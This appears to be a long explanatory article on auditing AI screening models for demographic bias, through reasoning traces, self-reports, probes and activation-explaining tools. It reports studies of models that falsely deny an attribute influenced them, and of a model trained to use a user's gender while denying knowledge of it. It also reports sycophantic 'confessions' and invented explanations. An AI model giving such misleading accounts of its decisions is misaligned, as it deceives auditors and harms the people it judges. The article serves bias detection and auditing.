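Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason at length, revealed no more of its influences on the loan task than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which starts from the same base model but lacks that training. Each model had three unverbalized influences and cited about 97% of the features that significantly affected its decisions. Earlier work had found that reasoning models mentioned artificial hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, much more often than other models did. That difference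 may not extend to influences that nobody has pointed out to the model, such as an applicant's ethnicity.

Reasoning can also change the decisions. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning on and off in three open models. The models predicted income, reoffending or credit default from records that stated the person's sex or race. The researchers compared 41,404 pairs of records that differed only in that attribute. The two records got different predictions in 1.7% of pairs without reasoning and 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed the difference in 620 pairs and introduced one in 3,508. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at ten points and forced an answer each time, the gap between the two records grew as the reasoning went on.

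The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the new flips. But more flips don't necessarily mean more favoritism. Reasoning widened the overall gap between groups in four of the nine combinations of model and task, narrowed it in four and barely changed it in one. Many of the new flips may occur because long reasoning is sensitive to any change of wording. Counting the flips after changing an irrelevant word instead of the attribute would show how many.

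The created flips are sometimes visible in the reasoning too. In one, Qwen3-32B's reasoning about a person's income was openly gendered. An auditor should therefore save the full reasoning as well as the short explanation that follows it. Generalizations about a group are one warning sign. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias, also labels reasoning that contradicts the model's final answer, invents facts or appeals to an outside authority.

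### Attributes the model mentions and dismisses

Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as verbalized even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it, so their search can discard an influence that the model explicitly denies. Such a denial is arguably worse than silence, because readers of the explanation get false assurance.

Grok 4.1 Fast's responses to the original applications mentioned so many features that the search's first filter removed 57% of them in the loan task and 87% in admissions. One feature removed in admissions was whether the applicant seemed to belong to a racial minority, which was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok's responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. The search reported a hidden effect of 2.6 points for GPT-4.1 and none for Grok.

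The researchers write that the bias operates identically in both models, but their filter had removed the feature before they could measure its effect on Grok. Their results tables mark such features as "verb.", which the captions define as significant but verbalized. According to an appendix, the label also covers features that the first filter dropped, so it does not show that a feature affected the decision.

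The search also treats Grok's open use of minority status in admissions the same as its disclaimers about demographics in loans, whether or not the disclaimers are true.

False disclaimers can be common. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, gave seven models dilemmas in which a man and a woman proposed different courses of action. Each model had to choose one and, in the same response, label the influence of gender on its choice. When the researchers swapped the sexes, 8% of the decisions changed on average, mostly toward whatever the woman proposed. They then calculated the share of these flipped pairs in which the model had labeled at least one choice "No Influence":

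| Model | Flipped pairs with a denial |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% |
| GLM4-9B | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% |

The two Llama models usually chose "Indirect Influence". This may not reflect greater insight, because a model that gave every decision this label would have a denial rate of zero. An auditor should check whether the label is more common when the decision flips than when it doesn't. Asking for a label may also affect the decisions. When Liu and colleagues stopped asking Qwen3-Max for one, the share of decisions that flipped rose from 5.6% to 7.4%. The employer's own prompt is therefore the better choice for the main audit, even though someone then has to classify the explanations.

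To score disclaimers separately, the auditor should test the influence on every case before applying any filter to the explanations. The next step is to sort the discordant pairs by what the explanations do with the attribute. Suppose the model in the running example were more talkative and the 90 pairs came out like this:

| Treatment of ethnicity in the explanations | Pairs | Arcuschin and colleagues' definition | Stricter definition |
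|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cites it as a reason | 9 | Verbalized | Verbalized |
| None cites it, but at least one dismisses it | 36 | Verbalized | Unverbalized |
| Neither cites nor dismisses it | 45 | Unverbalized | Unverbalized |

Under the first definition, the model verbalizes ethnicity in 45 of 90 pairs, or 50%, and the search drops the finding. Under the stricter one, it does so in only 9, or 10%, and the influence counts as unverbalized. The auditor should report all three counts to show that 40% of the flips came with a disclaimer.

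Some of the 36 disclaimers may be true, since some of the flips may be random. Finding that the 36 pairs favor A names wouldn't rule this out. If the model tends to add a disclaimer when it rejects someone with a B name, the pairs with disclaimers will favor A names even if every flip is random.

A better check is to rerun each of these résumés many times under both names. Suppose one of them gets an interview in 17 of 20 runs with the A name and 6 of 20 with the B name. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 1,000, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 36 résumés. For that applicant, the name affected the decision, and the model's statement that the name had no effect is false.

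## Asking the model whether the attribute mattered

A model's written reasoning may leave out an applicant's ethnicity simply because nobody asked about it. An auditor who wants a direct answer can ask one of three questions:

1. Did the name affect this decision?
2. Would you have decided differently if the applicant had a name from the other group?
3. How often do you favor one group over the other?

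The same model can be right to answer "no" to one of these questions and wrong to answer "no" to another. In the running example, the model made the same decision under both names for 910 of the 1,000 résumés, so "no" is the right answer to the second question for each of those 910. But the model would be wrong to say that it never favors either group.

The second question is the easiest to check, because the auditor can submit the résumé under the other name and see whether the decision changes. Anyone who can ask the question can usually run this test, so the model's prediction is useful mainly for finding out whether its answers can be trusted.

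### What a denial is worth

The model's answer is evidence only if it varies with whether the name affected the decision. A model that always says "no" is right about every résumé on which the name had no effect, but the auditor learns nothing from its answer. To measure how much the answers vary in this way, the auditor can rerun each résumé many times under both names, separate the résumés on which the name changes the chance of an interview from the rest, and ask the first question about both groups.

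Suppose the model denies that the name had any influence for 98% of the résumés where the name did not affect the decision and 95% of those where it did. Before asking about a new decision, the auditor thinks it equally likely that the name did or did not matter. Among 200 such decisions, the 100 unaffected ones would produce 98 denials and the 100 affected ones would produce 95. A denial therefore lowers the probability that the name mattered from 50% to 95/193, or about 49.2%.

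The odds of influence after an answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answer if there was an influence divided by its probability if there was none. For the denial, this ratio is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so the denial lowers the odds by only about 3%.

An admission has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, which raises a 50% probability that the name mattered to 71%. But the starting probability for any one résumé should usually be much lower. If the name affects 30 of 1,000 decisions, the model would make one or two true admissions and about 19 false ones, so about 7% of its admissions would be true.

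Real models' answers can be just as uninformative. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini admitted to an influence 71% of the time when there was one and 65% of the time when there wasn't. If we start out thinking an influence is 50% likely, an admission at those rates raises the probability to 52%, and a denial lowers it to 45%.

Asking again helps little. Twenty denials from the constructed model would lower the suspicion from 50% to 35% if they were independent, but a model tends to repeat its answer. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave highly consistent predictions of their own behavior when asked the same questions again, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, even though the predictions were barely related to the behavior.

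The screening model's answers also have to be more accurate than an outsider's guesses. An auditor can test this by giving a different model the same résumé and decision and asking it whether the name mattered. If the second model is right as often, the screening model's answers may reflect general knowledge about hiring or about AI, and the auditor did not need to ask that model in particular.

### Asking after a recommendation

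In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots for advice on choosing a university or a neighborhood. Some requests stated the user's race, while others only hinted at it through dialect or through details such as volunteering with an organization that mainly serves Black communities. After the model made its recommendations, the researchers asked it, "Did my race influence your recommendations?"

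They measured the effect by looking up how many people of the user's race lived in each recommended neighborhood or attended each recommended university. These are the average shares of Black residents in the neighborhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users, along with the share when the request gave no sign of race:

| Model | Model says race mattered | Model says it did not | No sign of race |
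|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

At least some of the denials were false. If all of them were true, recommendations that came with a denial would match those given without any sign of race, and the last two columns would be about the same. Averages can't identify which denials were false, and others may well have been true. When GPT-4o mini recommended universities to Black users and denied using race, the average Black share was 11.18%, compared with 11.17% without any sign of race. For white users, the models' recommendations barely changed, and the models rarely said that race had mattered.

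Recommendations were much more skewed when the models admitted using race than when they denied it, so the admissions are more informative than the denials. But someone who saw only the request, and answered "yes" whenever it stated the user's race, would probably have done about as well. The models almost always admitted using race when a user who was not white had stated it, and at most 7.7% of the time when the request only hinted at it. Stated race also skewed the recommendations most.

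The model could also read its own recommendations before answering, and a list of historically Black colleges makes the influence of race obvious. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does not count a self-report as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its earlier output. A screening model that has only answered "no interview" has no such list to read, so its answers about whether a name influenced it may be even less reliable than the chatbots' were.

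### Asking about general conduct

The third question is about a rate. In the audit by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo gave a general assurance that did not match its mortgage decisions, but one such case does not show that these answers are useless. A model's answers might still be higher for the decisions in which it favors a group most.

Blandfort and Pawar tested this on DiscrimEval. For several kinds of decision, they measured the gap between how often a model gave a favorable decision to people from various demographic groups and how often it gave one to a 40-year-old white man. They then asked the model to predict these gaps. The predictions correlated weakly with the model's behavior, even though there was plenty of model-specific behavior to predict. About three-quarters of the reliable variation in the gaps was specific to individual models.

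They then changed who the question was about and how much the model could see:

| What the model saw | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| The exact test cases | +0.26 | +0.26 |

Seeing the exact cases improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves scored slightly higher than the model's own predictions, at 0.29, and the average of their measured behavior scored 0.31. An auditor who had tested other models could therefore have predicted this model's gaps at least as well without asking it.

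The second row is also the closest test of the question about another name, because the model was given the case and had to predict how its decision would differ between two people. The result suggests that models can sometimes identify which cases are likely to produce biased decisions, but gives little reason to think that they can identify their own biases.

These correlations are imprecise, and five of the twelve model entries had gaps too noisy to score. In a separate analysis of the six smaller models, self-reports on DiscrimEval correlated with behavior at 0.35. The models' reports agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.74, as one would expect if they were all describing AI assistants in general. The one sign that they were doing more than this came when they saw the exact cases. Their predictions on DiscrimEval then carried a little information about their own behavior that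 the other models' behavior did not, with a partial correlation of 0.15. The researchers caution that this could still come from reading the cases well.

On six tests of harmful behavior, models that saw only a description gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general. This shift did not appear on DiscrimEval, where the questions concerned the direction of a gap and neither direction was clearly more flattering. That result gives an auditor little assurance about answers to a blunt question such as "Do you discriminate?", which has an obvious flattering answer.

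Rewording the questions did not solve the problem. On four of the other tests, the researchers asked models only how many behaviors on a list they would engage in, so that they never had to admit to a particular one. The answers were unrelated to the models' behavior. Slang and a reassurance that models "do this all the time" produced informative answers from one model on one test, but denials or noise from others. Describing exactly what the test measured made some denials stronger. When a description of exam cheating specified that it meant picking wrong answers for points, a Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to zero.

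### Models that can report what they have learned

The best evidence for self-reports comes from preferences that researchers put into a model themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as condos. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character picked the option with the higher weighted sum of attribute values, which were first rescaled to a common range.

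Suppose a character gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and only these two attributes matter. A condo with a ceiling value of 0.5 and an area value of 0.2 scores 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.2 = 32. A second condo, with values of 0.3 and 0.9, scores 80 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.9 = −12. The character therefore picks the first condo, although most people would prefer more space.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without this training. Because the weights were random and the models could not see their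 earlier choices, neither common sense nor rereading those choices explains the result.

Accuracy improved further when the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result the researchers know of for people, about 0.80. The training also improved reports about characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Common sense could account for some of this last result, since an outsider can also guess which qualities matter to people choosing a breakfast cereal.

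This shows that a model can state a numerical influence on its decisions that no text described to it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that this ability can develop much later than the behavior it describes. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on similar choices. After 1,000 steps, the largest model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By 3,000 steps, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models given the same training learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and two of them ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

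They then asked whether an accurate report comes from the same part of the model as the decision. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one model based on the early version of the largest model and one based on the late version. They taught these models new preferences by training small sets of extra weights, called adapters. Both models in each pair chose well, but only the late one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the decisions and to the reports, which gave two lists of numbers per model. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

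The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The reports relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. The decisions also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others. An intervention supported this explanation. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, reproducing a given share of the adapter's effect on the other task took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate reporters than in the others.

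An auditor could in principle use such a test to judge a model's denial without already knowing whether it is true. For now, the test can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones, because the scores overlap. A high score is good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. The test also relied on adapters that held one known preference, whereas a screening model's response to names could be spread throughout its weights.

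### Why this may not extend to demographics

The invented characters had strong preferences about attributes that the prompt stated in numbers. In the running example, the model has to infer ethnicity from a name, and the inference changes only a few decisions in a hundred. Companies also train their models to avoid expressing bias, whereas nobody had trained GPT-4o to deny a preference for low ceilings. A model could therefore report accurately how stated numbers influenced its choices but not how an inferred ethnicity did. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the ability extends beyond choices like those of the invented characters.

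A direct test would train models to give applicants with certain names a bonus or penalty of random size, then check whether the models' reports vary with it. None of these studies did this. Training a model to report its existing biases is also difficult because the training can change the behavior being reported. This happened when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models learned to predict some of their behavior, but the predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

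Researchers also disagree about whether successes like these count as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The model must use information about its internal state that the input alone does not provide, and it must represent that state as its own rather than merely be affected by it.

Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to an experiment in which models saw sentences with labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels that were unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. The models could therefore have succeeded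 in the original experiment by noticing what the sentences were about. Similarly, a model that sees a distinctively ethnic name and says that ethnicity may have affected its decision could be relying on what it has read about hiring discrimination.

The second condition concerns experiments like Lindsey's. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and also tried prompts that pushed the models toward a concept without injecting anything. The models often mistook these prompts for injections, which suggests that they noticed something unusual but couldn't tell whether it came from the prompt or from an injection.

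Singh and colleagues accept that the weight experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that its models may have stored facts about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them. This distinction matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher, because a stored fact such as "I favor A names" would be good evidence if it were accurate. But it would not establish that the name changed the decision about a particular applicant.

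A model can answer inaccurately even when its activations contain the correct information. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). Yet a probe on the activations of two of the models detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

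One of Ferrara's models always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but its stated confidence distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.647. An auditor might therefore learn more by asking a model for a probability than for a yes or no.

But asking the question can itself affect the number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate their moods, such as how happy they were, and used probes to measure the same moods before and after the question. Even where the ratings and probe scores were related, the score before the question explained on average only 2% of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6% for the score after it. Asking about the length of the previous response shifted the probe scores as much as asking about a mood did. If questions about ethnicity work similarly, the answer will mostly reflect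 the model's state after the auditor has mentioned ethnicity, rather than its state when it judged the applicant.

### Models trained to deny what they know

Some models are deliberately trained to give false denials. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to answer users' questions about themselves as if every user had the same gender. The training examples never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the answers. The researchers also trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender, and they say the method would work for almost any attribute, such as age or occupation.

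A denial from this model is not evidence either way, because its training produces the denial whether or not the assumed gender affected the answer. The answers may not reveal its influence either. For example, advice on what to wear to a wedding can suit a woman without mentioning that the user is one, and it looks like ordinary helpfulness.

Such a model shows that training can produce a model that uses an attribute while denying any knowledge of it, but it is not evidence that commercial models hide what they infer about applicants. Because researchers know what the model is hiding, they can also use it to test whether a method for uncovering hidden knowledge works.

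### Confessions under pressure

Users who suspect a chatbot of bias sometimes get it to agree with them. TechCrunch's *No, you can't get your AI to 'admit' to being sexist* describes one such case. A user called Cookie, who is Black, changed her profile picture to one of a white man and asked a Perplexity model whether it was ignoring her instructions because she was a woman. According to her saved chat logs, it replied that it didn't think a woman could "possibly understand quantum algorithms" and several other subjects well enough to have produced her work. Perplexity said that it could not verify the exchange and that several markers suggested the queries did not come from its service.

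If the logs are genuine, the sexist reply is evidence that the model can write sexist text in response to such a question, but much weaker evidence about why it had ignored her instructions. Her question had already supplied the explanation, and a model that tends to agree with users could have repeated it whatever the real cause was. Sending the same instructions several times from a man's profile and several times from a woman's would test the suspicion directly.

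Models also make up explanations when no one suggests a particular answer. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, describes two cases. In one, X briefly suspended the account of its chatbot Grok, and users who asked Grok why got inconsistent answers. Elon Musk then wrote that the suspension was an error and that Grok did not know the cause. In the other, a mother asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong in her son's delusional conversations with it, and ChatGPT wrote at length about how it had failed him.

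Models can report weights that never appeared in any text, so EPIC goes too far in concluding that chatbots cannot gain insight into their own workings beyond what is in their training data. But ChatGPT's account, even if correct, could have come only from reading the conversation, which the mother could have done herself.

An auditor can use leading questions in both directions to measure how readily a model agrees that an attribute influenced its decision. After the model rejects an applicant, the auditor asks in one conversation, "You rejected this applicant because the name sounded foreign, didn't you?" and in a separate conversation about the same decision, "The name made no difference, did it?" If the model agrees both times, its answer depends on the question rather than the decision. The auditor can also ask about something that could not have mattered, such as a middle initial that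 does not appear on the résumé. If the model agrees that the missing initial influenced its decision, it will probably agree that the name did too, whether or not that is true.

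## Probing the model's activations for the attribute

Ferrara's experiments with altered models showed that a model's activations can hold correct information even when its answers are wrong. An auditor who has the weights can therefore look for the applicant's ethnicity directly in the activations. The standard tool is a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. If an audit finds no gap, a probe can also help to interpret that result by showing whether the model registered the cue.

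### Training a probe

The auditor in the running example already has 2,000 labeled texts, since each résumé exists with an A name and a B name. The auditor runs each text through the model, saves the activations at one layer and one token, and fits this formula:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*))

Here the *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the résumé has an A name. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to maximize the probability of the correct labels, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

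In the two-number example near the start, the direction (0.6, −0.8) gave the A average a score of 1.6 and the B average a score of −3.4. Using that direction as the weights and setting *b* to 0.9 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The résumé with activations (3, 2) then scores 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Since σ(1.1) is 0.75, the probe gives it a 75% chance of having an A name.

Because the auditor doesn't know in advance which layer represents the attribute most clearly, they fit a probe at every layer, pick the best layer using one set of résumés, and measure that probe's accuracy on another set. The last token before the decision is usually the best one to probe, because the model computes its "yes" or "no" from the activations there. A probe on the name itself would succeed just because different names have different activations.

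The test set should also include people and cues that were not in the probe's training data. The two versions of a résumé should both go in the training set or both in the test set. Suppose the probe is right for 99% of new résumés with names from the training data, 93% of those with new names, and 70% of those where only hobbies suggest the group. A probe that has memorized a list of names could reach 99%. The 70% figure is the most informative about résumés without names. The test should also use new templates that change the wording of the employer's prompt, since a probe can depend on the exact text around the résumé.

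### Ruling out simpler explanations

A probe can easily overfit a large model's activations. Meta's Llama 2 13B has 5,120 numbers per token at each layer, and a classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labeling of 2,000 texts. Accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the attribute.

The auditor can measure how much the probe can memorize by giving each name a random label and training the probe again. If the retrained probe is right for 90% of new résumés with the same names, it has memorized individual names, and 95% accuracy with the real labels is weak evidence that the original probe detects ethnicity. The retrained probe's accuracy should fall to about 50% on names that weren't in its training data.

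A second control is a classifier that uses only the text, such as the word-counting program from the guessing test. If it does as well as the probe on the same split, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model inferred the attribute.

The auditor can also train the probe on texts that state the attribute, such as "I am Hispanic", and test it on texts that only hint at it, such as a list of hobbies. These two examples share no words, so a probe that classifies both correctly is probably detecting something the model derives from each.

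A probe with only two classes assigns A or B even to a résumé that contains no cues. Adding a "no information" class, with texts without cues as its training examples, gives the probe a label for such résumés.

### Probes for a chatbot's picture of its user

Probes for the attributes of a chatbot's user go back to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted to show users what Llama 2 Chat 13B had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations labeled with these attributes were hard to find, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat to generate 13,900. For example, the prompt for a male user asked for a conversation that reflected the user's gender.

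The researchers added the sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after the user's last message and trained probes on the activations at that sentence's last token. These "reading" probes were 94% to 98% accurate at their best layers. A second set, the "control" probes, used activations from the end of the user's message without the added sentence and were 91% to 96% accurate. The control probes are closer to what an auditor needs, because the added sentence prompts a guess the model might not otherwise make.

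Probe accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because accuracy would also rise if attention brought in only words that give the attribute away. The last token of the added sentence is the same in every conversation about a given attribute, so its activations start with no information about the user, and attention has to bring that information in layer by layer.

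The researchers also tested the probes on 19 real users. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, but there were only eight men and eleven women, so this gap could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues saw several cases where a probe misclassified the user but apparently detected what the model had inferred. In one, a man got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Scoring a probe only against people's true attributes can therefore underrate how well it detects the model's inferences.

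### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score means little without a simpler baseline for comparison. The floor is the score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs, such as the words of a conversation, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. The gap between them, called the headroom, is the range in which a probe can show that the model adds something.

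For a numerical attribute *T*, such as age in years, and simple inputs *O*, the floor is

1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)]/Var(*T*),

the share of the variation in *T* that *O* explains. If ages have a variance of 100 and knowing *O* leaves an average variance of 40, the floor is 0.6. The ceiling uses the same formula with the full input in place of *O*. For categories such as ethnicity, Garg uses accuracy instead. The probe's normalized score is

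*U* = (probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe for ethnicity has an accuracy of 0.95, a word counter run on the résumé has an accuracy of 0.93, and the best possible accuracy is 0.98. Then *U* is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, so the probe achieves 40% of the possible improvement over the word counter. If the word counter's accuracy were only 0.60, the same probe would achieve 92%.

When the headroom is this small, *U* is also imprecise. With 500 test résumés, an accuracy of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.931 to 0.969. Even if the auditor knew the floor and ceiling exactly, *U* could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.78.

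Résumés can leave a probe no headroom between the floor and the ceiling for two reasons. Names or other plain cues may already settle the answer, which raises the floor to the ceiling, or careful anonymization may leave almost nothing to infer from, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. If a probe's accuracy drops from 95% on ordinary résumés to 70% on anonymized ones, the reason may therefore be only that the anonymized text reveals less.

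Garg demonstrates this with a small network trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the share of variation that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling on that share also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

Garg then went back to the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released and trained classifiers on their words, word pairs and short strings of letters. These classifiers never saw the model's activations:

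| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text classifier, whole conversation | Text classifier, user's words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The published probes score 0.91 to 0.98, and so do classifiers given only the users' words. Every reading probe's score falls within the text classifier's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below the classifier for the whole conversation. Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which gives values of *U* from −0.24 to 0.27 for the reading probes. Because the text classifiers already score close to 1, comparing the scores directly is more reliable than using *U*.

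The accuracies therefore aren't evidence for or against the claim that the model forms a representation of its user. The invented users were supposed to reveal their attributes, so a probe would score about 0.95 whether the model had inferred those attributes or its activations only encoded the words that revealed them.

The text classifiers partly learned the style of the language model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained them on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama 2 Chat, their accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. A probe whose accuracy stayed higher on the same split would be evidence that the probed model adds information about the attribute beyond what the classifiers find in the text.

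Some other published probes do pass such a test. Garg examined probes that detect whether a statement is true. They were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a text classifier trained in the same way scored 0.49, no better than chance.

A low *U* means that the probe has not shown any inference beyond the wording. This should not reassure an employer, because a model can discriminate just as easily on the basis of an ethnicity that any word counter could detect.

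### From stated attributes to stereotyped cues

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses a design that avoids much of this problem. The researchers trained their probes only on short introductions, in which a user either stated an attribute, such as being 16 years old, or gave no demographic information. The probes had one class for each group and a "no information" class. Their accuracy on introductions was 100%, which is unsurprising when the text states the attribute.

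The researchers then simulated users who asked three open models for advice over six rounds and said nothing about themselves. The users mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men. At several points, the researchers temporarily inserted the sentence from Chen and colleagues' study and applied the probes.

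With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with Asian stereotypes. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0% and 24.6%. The introductions used to train a word counter would not have mentioned miso soup, so it would have almost no basis for linking the food to the group. That link must have come largely from the model, which the probes in the earlier study could not show.

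When the simulated users asked directly about their own demographics (e.g. "What is my race?"), the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. An auditor relying on those answers would have missed a shift that was clear in the activations.

A conversation about miso soup may activate the idea of Asia without the model treating the user as Asian, so it is less clear what the probe detected. When the user asked for a story about themselves at a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, which suggests that it can associate the user with Asia. An auditor could test this more directly by linking the cue to someone else, for example by having the user buy miso soup for a colleague. If the probe's prediction stayed the same, the probe would be tracking the topic.

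The "no information" class also became less reliable as conversations went on. Even in conversations without stereotypes, the age probes for Llama and Gemma increasingly predicted "child", and Gemma's other predictions became more random. It is therefore safer to compare predictions with those from neutral conversations of the same length than to rely on the raw predictions.

The probes' predictions sometimes contradicted the attribute a user had stated. When users gave one identity and then mentioned things associated with another, Llama's probes assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The effect was stronger in Gemma. For white and non-binary users, among others, its probes predicted the group associated with those things in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. A screening model could similarly treat an applicant's hobbies as evidence against an identity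 stated in the application.

### Putting activations into words

A probe for ethnicity can't reveal that the model has inferred an applicant's religion. Some newer tools turn activations into ordinary text, which may mention attributes that the auditor didn't think to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They report that its descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when these can be inferred from the context.

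The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the predicted activation matches the original.

One measure of the mismatch between the original and the reconstruction is 1 minus their cosine similarity (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). If the original is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the mismatch is 0.04.

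This score doesn't require the description to be true. If a résumé lists Tamil, the verbalizer might write "an engineer from Chennai" even though the résumé never mentions Chennai. Training doesn't penalize the false detail if it leads the reconstructor to roughly the right numbers. The verbalizer's initial training may add to the problem. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, so the verbalizer starts out practiced in writing plausible summaries.

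False details are common enough to worry about. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the tool makes false claims about the model's input at a rate that does not fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the standard method produced more unsupported details even as its descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do. A modified method limited the increase.

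Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the tool on auditing tasks, including one that checks whether its descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model. They reduced false claims and improved the results with several changes, such as using more than one layer and token. Performance on every test improved early in training, but long training could worsen it on some auditing tasks.

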